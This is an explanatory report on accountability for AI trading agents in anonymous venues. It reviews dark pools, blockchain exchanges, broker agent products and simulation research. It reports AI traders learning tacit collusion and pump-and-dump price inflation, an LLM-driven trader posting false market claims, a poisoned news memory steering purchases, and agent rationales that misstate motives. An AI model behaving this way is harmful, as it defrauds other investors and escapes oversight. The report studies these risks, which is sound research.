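# Accountability for AI agents that trade in anonymous or opaque markets

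## What is an anonymous trading venue, and what does it take to hold a trader to account?

An AI trading agent is software that chooses its own trades, using either a learned policy or a language model like those behind ChatGPT. It acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money is at stake. It trades on a venue, which is any place or system that matches buyers with sellers, such as a stock exchange, a private pool, a program on a blockchain, or a marketplace where agents buy services from one another.

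Organised markets have rules against deceiving other traders or fixing prices with them. Enforcing those rules means finding out who did what, and many venues deliberately make that difficult by letting traders hide their orders, their names or both. When an AI agent makes the trade, the reason for it is hidden too.

### What a trader can hide

No venue hides everything from everyone, so the word "anonymous" covers several different arrangements.

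A trader can hide the order itself. On an ordinary stock exchange, most waiting orders are listed in a book that anyone can read, such as an order to buy 300 shares at $20.01 or to sell 500 at $20.03. A dark pool is a private venue that does not display orders before it executes them. Outsiders learn of an order there only when the finished trade is reported (Aldridge 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*).

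Even the pool's own users see very little. In *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem*, Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues (2009) worked out what a trader can learn by sending orders. If the trader sends *v* shares and *s* shares are waiting on the other side, then min(*s*, *v*) shares trade. A trader who sends 1,000 shares and gets 600 filled knows that exactly 600 were waiting, but one who gets all 1,000 filled knows only that there were at least 1,000. The paper's algorithm uses these results to estimate, for each pool, the chance that at least a given number of shares is waiting. It sends each successive share to the pool where that chance is highest, then updates the estimates. The researchers proved that this reaches a near-optimal split reasonably fast, provided each pool's hidden supply follows a stable pattern. So anyone who sends enough orders can learn about the quantities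 in a hidden book, but not the names of the traders behind them.

Even displayed exchanges usually hide traders' names. The buyer of those 500 shares at $20.03 sees the price and size but never learns who sold them. The seller's broker knows who the seller is, and the exchange knows which broker sent the order.

A pseudonym is a lasting label, such as a wallet address on a blockchain, that hides the holder's identity but lets others see the whole trading history under that label. Holders usually get around this exposure by opening more wallets, which costs almost nothing.

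In the last kind of concealment, the reason for a trade is hidden inside the agent. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an invented case in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. A doctored headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters an agent's news feed on day 1, and the agent stores a note that the outlook for the chipmaker Nvidia is good. Because of that note, the agent buys 3,000 shares in two purchases over the next few days, and a loss on day 9 leads to a review. The reviewer knows the account, the owner and every order, but cannot tell from these why the agent bought.

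### Five venues compared

A centralised crypto exchange, a newer kind of venue than the dark pool, is a company that holds its customers' coins and matches their trades in its own database. The blockchain records deposits and withdrawals, but only the company's database records the trades in between.

A blockchain exchange has no such company in the middle. Typically, a program holds a pool of two assets and sets the price with a formula based on how much of each is left. Aldridge describes how "block builders" take the exchange's place by deciding which transactions go through and in what order. Builders can often see a pending order before it settles, even when the trader's name is hidden, so they or their partners can trade ahead of it.

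Software agents on an agent marketplace search, haggle and pay with little human involvement. They often trade services such as data, computing time or a piece of work. Developers have published protocols for payment and identity between agents, but sharing a protocol is not enough for an agent to identify who is responsible for the other one.

The table gives the typical position. Details differ by country and by operator, and agent marketplaces are too new to have a settled pattern.

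| Venue | Counterparty sees | Venue operator sees | Regulator sees | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed exchange | Price and size, no name | Every order and the broker behind it | Order records, and the client's name through the broker | Displayed orders and finished trades, no names |
| Dark pool | Its own fill | Every order and the subscriber behind it | Order records, and the client's name through the broker | Finished trades only |
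| Centralised crypto exchange | Price and size, no name | Every order and account, plus identity papers if it collects them | What the operator hands over | The orders and trades that the operator chooses to publish |
| Blockchain exchange | A wallet address or a pool of assets | Often no more than the public | The public record, plus names from firms where wallets cash out | Every settled trade, with wallet addresses |
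| Agent marketplace | Messages, and any credentials the other agent shows | Accounts, messages and payments on its own system | What the operator hands over | Usually little beyond the listings |

### Why honest investors want cover

Suppose a pension fund has to buy 400,000 shares at about $20, and the order book shows 5,000 on offer. If the fund displays the whole order, sellers raise their prices and faster traders buy shares first to resell to the fund. If that raises the average price by ten cents, the fund's members lose $40,000. The fund can reduce this cost by splitting the order into small pieces, and by sending some of them to a dark pool.

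The theory goes back to a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, which Aldridge summarises. A trader with private information mixes orders in with those of "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker, a dealer who stands ready to trade with all comers, sees only the total and sets the price from it. In the model's simplest form

price = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*), with λ = σᵥ / 2σᵤ,

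where *p*₀ is the price before trading, *x* is the informed order and *u* the noise. The term σᵥ measures how uncertain the asset's value is and σᵤ how large noise trading usually is. Double the noise, and each share traded moves the price half as much. Put names on the orders and the market maker could tell *x* from *u*, which would end the camouflage. The trouble for enforcement is that the camouflage works equally well for an analyst who did the research and for an insider with a stolen earnings report.

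Some evidence, from simulation only, also suggests that hidden order books make traders better off as a group. Aldridge simulated 20,000 traders and found that their total welfare was 17% higher in a dark pool than on a displayed exchange. One argument for this result is that people who cannot see their place in a queue have less reason to leave it. The simulated traders differ in how they value the asset, which side they take and how much they lose by waiting. None of them tries to deceive the others, so the result supports having dark pools but does not show how much cheating happens in them.

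### Manipulation and collusion

Manipulation is trading or messaging that gives a false picture of price, supply or demand. Three forms recur in the cases.

Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. For example, a trader who wants to buy 500 shares cheaply posts offers to sell 50,000, waits for the price to dip, buys the 500, and cancels the offers.

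Wash trading means trading with oneself or an accomplice to make a market look active. For example, one person might sell a token back and forth between two of their own wallets 500 times to push it up the volume rankings.

In a pump-and-dump, someone buys an asset, drives its price up by promotion or trading, and sells to the buyers this attracts. A group might buy an obscure token at one cent, have a hundred social-media accounts promote it, and sell all their holdings at five cents.

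Collusion is a different wrong, because traders can collude without deceiving anyone about anything except whether they are competing. Collusion is explicit when the parties agree to it, as when two dealers agree in a chat room not to quote a gap between buying and selling prices narrower than ten cents. Tacit collusion produces the same ten-cent gap without an agreement or messages, because each dealer has learned that the other will instantly match a narrower quote, and so has stopped offering one. Researchers have produced this pattern between learning algorithms in simulated markets. It poses a problem for US antitrust law, whose ban on price-fixing applies only when there is an agreement.

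Each of these offences depends on what other traders can see. Spoofing works only if they can see the false orders, so there is little scope for it when the order book is fully hidden. Wash trading works only if they can see the trades but not that the same party is on both sides.

### Three kinds of trading software

A fixed-rule bot follows rules that its programmer wrote and a reviewer can read. A reinforcement-learning trader starts without a strategy, tries actions in a real or simulated market, and shifts towards those that earned a reward, usually profit. The resulting policy is a large set of numbers that nobody wrote and that is hard to read, although a reviewer can freeze it and run it again on the same data. A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary English, reads prices and news, and places orders through a connection to a broker.

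How much the principal decides depends on the instructions, whether the software is called a bot or an agent. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker, gives customers sample instructions for their agents. One is to buy $100 of a certain stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. A language model following the first instruction has no more discretion than a bot, but under the second it picks every stock, and the customer may not have heard of any of them.

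According to Ren and colleagues, existing oversight of trading software assumes that someone has written down the logic behind a decision, that the system's only state is the firm's book of positions, and that an approved version will do the same thing again when given the same inputs. Language-model agents violate all three assumptions. An agent's written rationale can misstate why it acted. The agent also carries memory from one session to the next, and corrupted memory can shape later orders without triggering any risk control. Its decisions do not reliably repeat, and the vendor may update the model in the meantime. A frozen reinforcement-learning policy is a milder case. Its logic isn't written down in readable form, but it can usually repeat its decisions when given the same inputs, so an investigator can experiment on it.

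Professional desks may use all three at once. The trade publication A-Team Insight describes a layered setup in which fixed engines make the fast, high-stakes decisions, learning systems adjust timing and routing within set limits, and a language-model "copilot" gives advice but leaves the decision to people.

### The four steps of accountability

Holding a trader to account takes four steps, and a case can fail at any of them.

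1. Detect the conduct. Someone has to notice that a pattern of orders or trades looks like spoofing, wash trading or collusion.
2. Attribute it. Attribution means tracing the trade to an account, then to the agent that used the account, and finally to the principal behind the agent.
3. Prove fault. US fraud law requires scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Other rules ask only whether a firm supervised its systems properly.
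4. Impose a sanction or repair the loss. This needs a person or assets within a court's reach.

Different kinds of concealment obstruct different steps in holding a trader to account. In a dark pool, outsiders struggle to detect misconduct because they never see the orders. Once the operator or a regulator spots something, though, the operator's records lead fairly directly to a subscriber. On a blockchain exchange, anyone patient enough can find two wallets passing a token back and forth, but they may never learn who holds them. When a language-model agent trades from a named brokerage account, detecting misconduct and identifying the account holder are relatively easy. The third step, establishing what the principal intended or should have foreseen, is much harder.

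Contracts settle less about accountability than they appear to. Robinhood tells customers that they are responsible for the trades their agents place and that they assume all the risk. This allocates losses between broker and customer, but it doesn't give a prosecutor proof of intent or give a remedy to the stranger on the other side of a manipulated trade.

### How far AI agents trade in late 2026

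The retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI models to outside services. The agent trades from a separate account that holds only what the customer puts there. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, or about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Many were experimenting, and a Robinhood executive said some seemed to use the agents mainly for research. In late September the company offered its own agents to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

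Agent accounts still hold little money. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call, puts their total at over $250 million, about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the call that use was accelerating. Neither the number of accounts nor their balance measures trading volume, and an agent that trades all day can turn over a small balance many times.

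How much these agents do unsupervised depends on a setting. On Robinhood, the customer must approve each trade by default but can let the agent trade without asking, according to the product page *Put institutional power to work*. Interactive Brokers (2026) launched a similar service on 21 October, covering more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds worldwide. Bulusu (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that clients set the criteria, and orders can then be placed without approval of each trade.

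Charles Schwab has been more guarded. Its pilot lets traders connect one AI model, which cannot move client funds, and Schwab keeps control of the login, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). A week later, Cohen (2026) reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that Schwab blocks agents trying to log in to accounts on clients' behalf. This matters for attribution because an agent that signs in with the customer's password can look just like the customer, while one with its own account and connection leaves a trace in the broker's records.

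Institutions are further behind, at least in using agents to place orders. Professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in thinking so, but a survey covered by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, also found little autonomy, even though nearly half the firms had generative AI in production. Much of that use does not extend to placing orders. For example, the hedge fund firm Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT, which according to the CFA Institute generates, codes and back-tests trading ideas.

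Some managers expect this to change. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that large US banks have begun giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. One executive quoted in *AI could shrink trader roles* wondered whether a desk of ten traders might become eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager.

All of these figures come from firms that know who their customers are. A wallet address doesn't show whether its user is a person, a bot or an AI agent, so any equivalent count for blockchain exchanges would be guesswork.

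## Can AI traders learn to collude or manipulate prices without being told to?

In simulated markets, AI traders can learn to collude and manipulate prices without being told to. Trading software given only the goal of making a profit has learned to hold back from competing, much as a cartel would. In other experiments, it has learned to push up a price and then sell to trend-followers, or to slant its social-media posts about a stock. There is much less evidence from real securities markets, partly because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*.

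### How a Q-learning agent learns

The best-developed of these experiments uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet (a "state") and a column for every action it can take. Each entry, Q(*s*, *x*), estimates the total profit that will follow from taking action *x* in state *s*, including profit in later rounds. After each trade the agent revises the single entry it has just used:

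new Q(*s*, *x*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *x*) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(*s*′, ·)]

Here π is the profit just made, *s*′ is the next state, and max Q(*s*′, ·) is the highest entry in that state's row. The discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, makes later profits count for less. The forgetting rate α sets how much weight the newest experience gets.

Suppose the entry for a large order is 100, with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95. The agent places the order, makes 20, and moves to a state whose best entry is 120. This experience is worth 20 + 0.95 × 120 = 134, so the entry rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 134 = 103.4. If the order had instead lost 300 through bad luck, the experience would have been worth −186 and the entry would have fallen to 71.4. In both cases, every other entry in the table is unchanged.

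Usually the agent exploits what it has learned by picking the action with the highest entry in the row. Sometimes it explores by picking an action at random, which it does less often as training goes on. The rule doesn't refer to other traders, so rivals affect the agent only by changing its profits and the prices it sees.

### A simulated market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put agents of this kind into an extended version of Kyle's model, in which noise trading conceals informed orders. Each round introduces a new short-lived asset, similar to an option about to expire. Two speculators know exactly what it will pay. Besides them and the noise traders, a third group ignores the news and buys more when the price is below its long-run average and less when it is above. These might be retail investors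 following chart patterns, or pension funds hedging. The market maker sets the price by balancing the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset.

Only the speculators use Q-learning. The market maker re-estimates its pricing formula from the last 10,000 rounds, and the other two groups follow fixed rules. Each speculator sees the asset's current value, last round's value and last round's price, and chooses among 15 order sizes. The price and values are rounded to a grid, so each speculator's Q-table has 46,500 entries.

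The researchers worked out what competition and a cartel would look like, which provides a basis for judging what the agents learn. The table below applies their formulas to a round in which the asset is worth 1 more than average and each unit bought raises the price by 0.002, roughly the figure in their main setting.

| | A's order | B's order | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 167 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
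| Both trade as a cartel | 125 | 125 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| A breaks ranks | 188 | 125 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

Smaller orders move the price less, so traders A and B both earn more if they both place small orders. But if B places small orders, A earns even more by placing large ones. Collusion therefore fails in a single round and can last only if the traders expect to trade again.

The paper scores the agents on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the cartel's:

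Δ = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little noise, the average score over 1,000 simulated runs was about 0.75. The agents earned about 10% more than competitors would, while a perfect two-member cartel in this market could earn only 12.5% more.

### Little noise: a price threshold keeps orders small

When noise traders trade little, the previous round's price shows fairly accurately how heavily the speculators traded. Dou and colleagues explain how the agents come to use that price.

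1. Early in training both agents act mostly at random. Against a rival acting at random, large orders do better on average, so both tables come to favour large orders in every state.
2. As exploration fades, both agents keep placing large orders. The price moves a long way each round, profits are poor, and the entries for this "large price move" state sink.
3. Now and then the price moves only modestly. A large order at that point leads straight back to the poor state, so its entry sinks as well. The agents rarely try small orders there, and the entries for those keep their old values.
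4. Eventually the entry for a large order falls below the entry for a small one. Both agents switch to small orders after a modest price move, earn more, and the updates confirm the switch.

From then on, the agents place small orders as long as the price stays near its usual level, and large ones after it has moved past a threshold. Economists call the large orders a punishment because they make it unprofitable to abandon the small ones first, but neither agent works out that a rival has cheated. Each has only learned which order size is most profitable after which price.

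The researchers tested this explanation in several ways. They forced one trained agent to place a larger order for a single round. It profited immediately, but in the next round both agents traded heavily and earned less than usual. The researchers also shocked the noise traders' orders. A shock equal to 0.25% of a speculator's typical order produced no reaction on average, while shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all produced heavy trading of about the same size, which faded after two rounds. This pattern is consistent with a threshold that triggers heavy trading. In the most convincing test, they removed the supposed cause by training agents that could not see the last round's price, and the excess profit disappeared.

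However, the score depends on how the researchers set the forgetting rate and how quickly exploration fades. They call the profits robustly high, but the low-noise score ranges from about 0.2 to 0.8 across the sixteen combinations they report. With four or more speculators, it declines as the group grows. The mechanism also requires many investors who ignore the news. When there are few, the market maker concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the order flow, and the speculators have to trade so cautiously to avoid revealing what they know that noise dominates the price. The threshold strategy then fails at any level of noise.

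### Much noise: bad luck drives out large orders

In a noisy market, an agent can infer almost nothing from the last price about what its rival did. Even so, a flaw in how the agents learn leads them to earn more than they would if they competed.

In the earlier example, one unlucky loss cut the entry for a large order from 100 to 71.4. If the entry for a small order is 95, the agent now switches to small orders. Because it no longer places large ones, it never revises their entry, and the low estimate remains. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because an agent that overrates an order keeps placing it, and further experience brings the estimate back down. Large orders are more exposed to price swings, so they are the ones the agent wrongly discards. Exploration could in principle correct this, but in a noisy market a few random trials give little information.

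Both agents therefore end up placing small orders, as a cartel would, although neither responds to the other. When the researchers forced one agent to trade heavily for a round, it profited at the other's expense, and the other did not respond. They call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the low-noise one "artificial intelligence".

The collusion score falls as noise begins to obscure the price, then rises again at higher noise levels as bad luck leads the algorithms to abandon more of the large orders. Goldstein has since said that collusion appears at low and high noise "but not in the middle". In the 2025 paper, however, the average score stays above zero at every noise level. Collusion is weakest in the middle, where some runs settle into one mechanism and some into the other.

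### Did the agents just learn badly?

High profits in a simulation may mean only that the agents explored too little to learn that they could earn more by competing. If so, a more capable algorithm would remove the problem.

For the noisy market, the paper's figures largely support this objection. A lower forgetting rate averages over more past trades and so reduces the bias. The score fell from about 0.8 when both agents' rates were 0.1 to about 0.2 when both were 0.001. When only one agent had the low rate, that agent scored about 1.2, more than its share of a perfect cartel, and the other scored about 0.1. A firm in such a market therefore has a strong incentive to buy the better algorithm. Dou and colleagues reply that if everyone upgrades, everyone's profit shrinks. When they let agents learn their own forgetting rates, the agents could settle on high ones and stay "stupid" together.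 This is limited reassurance, because engineers at a real firm choose the algorithm and can see what an upgrade would earn.

The low-noise result is more convincing. Poor learning alone would not explain why the profit vanishes when the agents can no longer see the last price, or why they react to a rival's large order. Still, stale estimates help start the pattern, in the third step above, and the researchers concede that the outcome only approximates the equilibrium that perfectly rational traders could sustain.

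Other simulations give mixed support. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), agents using neural networks behaved broadly as a well-informed rational trader would, but their profits fell short when many of them interacted, because each agent's exploration added noise to prices and disrupted the others' learning. More AI traders meant less profit in that market, whereas a cartel would raise profits. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that learning bidders kept their rewards above competitive levels, particularly when limits on the power network were binding, and that the outcomes met several separate tests for tacit collusion. The researchers call their results an alarm bell but not conclusive.

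### Can there be collusion without an agreement?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, published soon after the Wharton paper drew attention, Brown (2025) objected to the paper's use of the word "collusion". Brown argued that collusion means having a secret agreement, yet the paper's abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". Brown counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages.

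This is fair as a point about ordinary English and US antitrust law, but Dou and colleagues define the word differently. They call an outcome collusive if the traders together earn more than competitors would, and if any of them could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Both conditions concern behaviour, and renaming the result would not change the measured profits.

A narrower definition of collusion, common in economics, requires a scheme that rewards restraint and punishes departures from it. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) applied that test to two learning agents that were each trading a large block of stock. The agents departed from the competitive outcome, but the researchers declined to call this tacit collusion in the narrower sense because they could not tell whether the agents' reactions amounted to punishment.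 By the same test, only the low-noise half of the Wharton result qualifies, and the noisy half is better described as two traders making the same mistake, which happens to be profitable.

The remedy depends on the cause. Changing what agents can see may break the pattern if they are responding to each other through the price. If they have merely learned badly, hiding the price will do nothing, but better algorithms might help.

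Either way, the effects on other investors are similar. When speculators hold back, the price reflects less of their information and the market becomes less liquid. In the low-noise simulation, each speculator made about 54 a round, and the investors who ignored the news together lost about 108. Most of that loss is the normal cost of trading against someone better informed. Going by the 10% figure, collusion accounts for about 5 of each speculator's 54. With much more noise, the speculators again made about 54 each, but 20 of their combined 108 came from noise traders and 88 from the investors who ignored the news.

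Goldstein concludes that the absence of messages is weaker evidence against collusion when the traders are software, which may not need to communicate to collude. Authorities have looked for messages or intent because people seldom manage to collude without talking, and experiments with human subjects support this. This does not settle whether the law should stop requiring intent. Agents built on language models can also write to each other in plain English, as human cartels do, which the Q-learners could not.

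### Agents that plan can inflate a price together

The Q-learners described so far react to the last round and look ahead only through the numbers in their tables. In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) gives the agents a planning module that anticipates how today's trades will change the situation they face later. The market also now includes trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who want to trade against any mispricing but lack the means to correct it fully.

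Suppose good news lifts an asset's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy heavily together and push the price to $112. The rise attracts trend-followers, and the speculators sell to them as the price falls back to $105. The same scheme works downwards after bad news. The dollar figures are invented, but the simulations produced this price path. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the last stage a "crash-like reversal".

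This is harder to coordinate than trading less. Once the price has reached $112, each speculator would prefer to sell before the other does, so a plan that suited both at the start no longer does. And if one of them spoils the scheme early, no large bubble forms, so the other has little means of punishing it. The planning agents overcame both obstacles, without exchanging messages, by learning a more elaborate set of price thresholds. Agents using ordinary Q-learning did not produce the same price path.

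In effect, this is a pump-and-dump carried out by trading alone. These agents made prices more volatile and more prone to sudden falls, whereas agents that hold back, as in the earlier result, make a market duller and less informative. However, the result depends on strong trend-following by traders the researchers put into the model. Real traders who repeatedly lost money to the same scheme might change their habits or leave.

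### A trading agent with a social-media account

A trader can also mislead people with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning trader control of a language model and let it post about the stock it was trading. Byrd returned to the subject in a November 2025 conference paper, *The Accidental Pump and Dump*.

The trader's policy was a neural network that produced two numbers about every 30 seconds. The first set how many shares to buy or sell. The second, between −1 and 1, set the mood of a post. The program turned this number into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them, along with recent orders, to a small Llama model, which wrote the post. The trader's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and nobody told the trader what the second number did.

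The agent's target was a simple program that read a sample of posts about once a minute, scored their mood, and bought or sold accordingly. The agent and the program both traded on a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund over five days. One of the agent's posts predicted a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" for Apple. Another described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not taken place.

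Byrd compared runs in which the agent could post with runs in which it could only trade. Posting raised its average profit per one-hour session by 50%, from about $533 to about $803, and profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to manipulate the mood of its posts for gain.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above $1,600 for most of the securities. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error on the $270 gain is about $200, so chance could account for it. A comparison matched by stock and day might be more precise, but the paper does not give one. The program that read the posts also lost only about $2 more per session than before, so nearly all of the agent's extra profit must have come from elsewhere in the market, where replayed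 orders could not react to its actions.

Two other features of the experiment made the agent's task easier. First, Byrd measured the effect of posting using the same hour of data that the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without the other program, the agent's average profit fell from over $500 on its training data to about $20 on later data from the same day. Second, the program that read the posts could not learn. Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can, to find out how much manipulation would make it ignore the feed.

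The experiment does establish that the design has no safeguard against false posts. The agent could set the tone of its posts regardless of what it had observed about the company, and its reward did not depend on whether the posts were true. Byrd showed in 2022 that a learning trader can similarly learn to spoof, because spoofing can be the most profitable policy when other traders react to the order book.

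### Overpricing with no rival to watch

A theoretical result relies even less on the idea of conspiracy. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market with two learners, a maker who decides how strongly the price responds to trades and a taker who decides how much to buy or sell. They represent the two sides of a whole market, not two particular firms.

Each round the price moves for two reasons, the effect of the trade and outside news:

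*P*ₜ₊₁ = (*P*ₜ + δₜ) × εₜ₊₁

where δₜ is the push from the trade and εₜ₊₁ is the news, which averages 1 and so has no tendency up or down. The "fundamental" price is what the same news would have produced with every δ set to zero. Overpricing is persistent if the gap between the two keeps growing without limit.

Each side tries to increase the market value of what it holds, which is its cash plus its shares at the current price. In the model, the maker expects no profit from the trade itself, so each side's expected gain in a round equals the expected rise in the price times the number of shares it holds. Neither side can hold a negative number of shares, so if both hold some, both gain when the price goes up.

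Suppose buys and sells are equally likely, a typical buy raises the price by 2% and a typical sell lowers it by 1%. On average the logarithm of the price then drifts upwards by

½ ln(1.02) + ½ ln(0.99) ≈ 0.0049

per round relative to the fundamental. After 100 rounds the price would typically stand about 63% too high. Foscari and colleagues prove that whenever this drift is positive the overpricing persists. They also prove that learners which keep adjusting their strategies in whatever direction raises their own wealth will reach that region in finite time. Part of their incentive is competitive and favours trades that leave the price alone, but the shared interest in a higher price is enough to carry them there. It makes no difference whether they look one round ahead or into the indefinite future.

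This mechanism involves no threshold or punishment, and neither side has to detect what the other is doing. That makes it simpler than Dou and colleagues' mechanism and harder to describe as collusion. The total number of shares and the total cash in the model never change, so the two sides together get richer only on paper. The harm would fall on people who rely on the price, such as the farmers in the paper's example, who plant too much wheat because its price has risen for no good reason.

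The theorem depends on its assumptions, most importantly that every trader's only aim is the current value of their portfolio. Short sellers, who profit when prices fall, drop out of the calculation because their positions cancel against other traders' when added up across the market. In a real market, they can still bring an inflated price down.

### How far do simulations carry over to real markets?

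Goldstein argues that this kind of research largely avoids the usual worry about laboratory experiments, that people may behave differently in them, because an algorithm does not distinguish a simulation from a real market. Goldstein therefore considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets.

This only partly addresses the worry. An agent that cannot tell a test from a live market will apply the same learning rule in both, but what it learns depends on the market it is in. In the noise result, identical code learned a threshold strategy in one simulated market and a bad habit in another. Also, only simple learners can be assumed unable to tell a test from a live market. A language-model agent reads text about its situation and may well notice that it is in a test.

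Time is the most obvious difference. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until the agents' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second in a 6.5-hour trading day, even the shortest run would last more than three years. At one round per millisecond, the shortest would fit into a day, but the longest would still take more than eight years. The asset's value would have to follow the same pattern and the rival would have to use the same algorithm the whole time, but real markets change sooner than that. A firm could train its agent in a simulator instead, but the agent would then adapt to the simulated rivals, which may differ from those it trades against in the real market.

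The simulated speculators are also unusually alike. In the main experiments, they use the same algorithm with the same settings, and both know the asset's value exactly. Dou and colleagues found that similarity helps the agents collude but is not essential, since their profits when noise was low persisted even with different forgetting rates. They plausibly suggest that real firms may become alike by building on the same underlying models, but they do not measure this.

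None of this rules out the danger. Live markets already use reinforcement learning, for example in an order type that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved for Nasdaq. Dou and colleagues also cite research on German petrol stations as field evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level, though petrol stations post their prices openly and trade no securities. Dou and colleagues describe their own study as qualitative and a "proof-of-concept", which fits the evidence better than Goldstein's later confidence.

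A trading firm could retrain a copy of its own agent without access to past prices, as the researchers did, and check how much of the profit disappears. A large drop would not prove collusion, because past prices are useful for honest reasons too. To distinguish collusion from honest use, the firm would have to force a rival's order in a simulation and see whether its agent starts trading at a loss in response.

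## Does anonymity help colluding agents or get in their way?

Anonymity both helps and hinders colluding agents. It makes it harder for the authorities to detect collusion and identify the colluders, but also harder for colluders to notice when a partner cheats. The outcome therefore depends on who can still recognise whom. Enforcement may be hardest when agents know one another by lasting pseudonyms but the authorities cannot identify the principals behind them.

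### How colluders catch a cheat

Members of a cartel all gain from a high price, but each can gain more by secretly undercutting it. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that policing a cartel is a problem of information. Once members detect a secret price cut, they can match it and remove the cheater's advantage. If they detect cuts only slowly, they have to keep the price close to the competitive level so that cheating isn't worth much.

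How easily rivals detect a cheat depends on how many secret discounts it gives. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount. The chance that it hears about at least one of 100 discounts is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 1,000 discounts it is almost 100%. Stigler concluded that cartels would often keep prices up for small buyers even while cutting them for large ones. By the same reasoning, a trading agent that deviates in hundreds of small trades gives its rivals hundreds of chances to notice.

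Cartel members often get no direct word of cheating and have to infer it from lost business. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. A fair die would produce a result at least that bad about 8% of the time, so the player can't be sure of being cheated. After 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, luck is no longer a believable explanation. AI agents that trade thousands of times a day can gather such evidence quickly, but if the trades are anonymous, they may not know which rival to suspect.

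Governments often open sealed bids in public and show each bidder's name and price. Stigler considered this the ideal way to detect price-cutting, so a practice meant to keep public purchasing honest can also help bidders maintain a cartel. He expected collusion to be much weaker where the important buyers keep changing, because rivals cannot tell whether the firm that wins a new customer cut its price.

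The methods that best stop cartel members from cheating each other also tend to expose the cartel. If the members fix each firm's share of the market, none of them gains by cutting prices, but the firms' output records hold lasting traces of the scheme. Antitrust law therefore pushes colluders towards schemes that are harder for outsiders to detect but also harder for members to enforce.

### Price wars in which nobody has cheated

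Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can survive when its members see only the market price. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand happens to be weak. So the firms settle on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, they all hold back production. When the price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods, then hold back again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a costly price war more likely, and in a stable cartel these two effects balance.

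In Green and Porter's model, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still recur when demand is weak. The firms know that nobody has cheated, but they respond to low prices anyway because cheating would become profitable if they didn't. Green and Porter showed that price wars can be part of how a working cartel operates, although many observers had taken them as a sign that attempts to collude were failing. This gives the authorities a pattern to look for in market data.

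The model suits an anonymous market because its firms cannot single out a suspected cheat and can only punish everyone, including themselves. Green and Porter thought the scheme was complex enough that firms would naturally need an explicit agreement. The Q-learning agents in the low-noise simulations arrived at a similar price threshold without an agreement.

### How much detection does a cartel need?

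A simple formula gives a rough answer. Let *c* be an agent's profit in a round when all collude, *d* its profit in a round when it alone deviates, and *n* its profit in a round when all compete. Let *b* be the discount factor, like ρ in the Q-learning rule. If the agent deviates once, its rivals notice with probability *q* and then compete in every later round. Otherwise, collusion continues. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) explains this strategy, known as a "grim trigger".

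Colluding throughout is worth *c*/(1 − *b*). Deviating once is worth

*d* + *b* × [*q* × *n* + (1 − *q*) × *c*] / (1 − *b*).

Collusion holds if deviating is worth no more than colluding, which simplifies to

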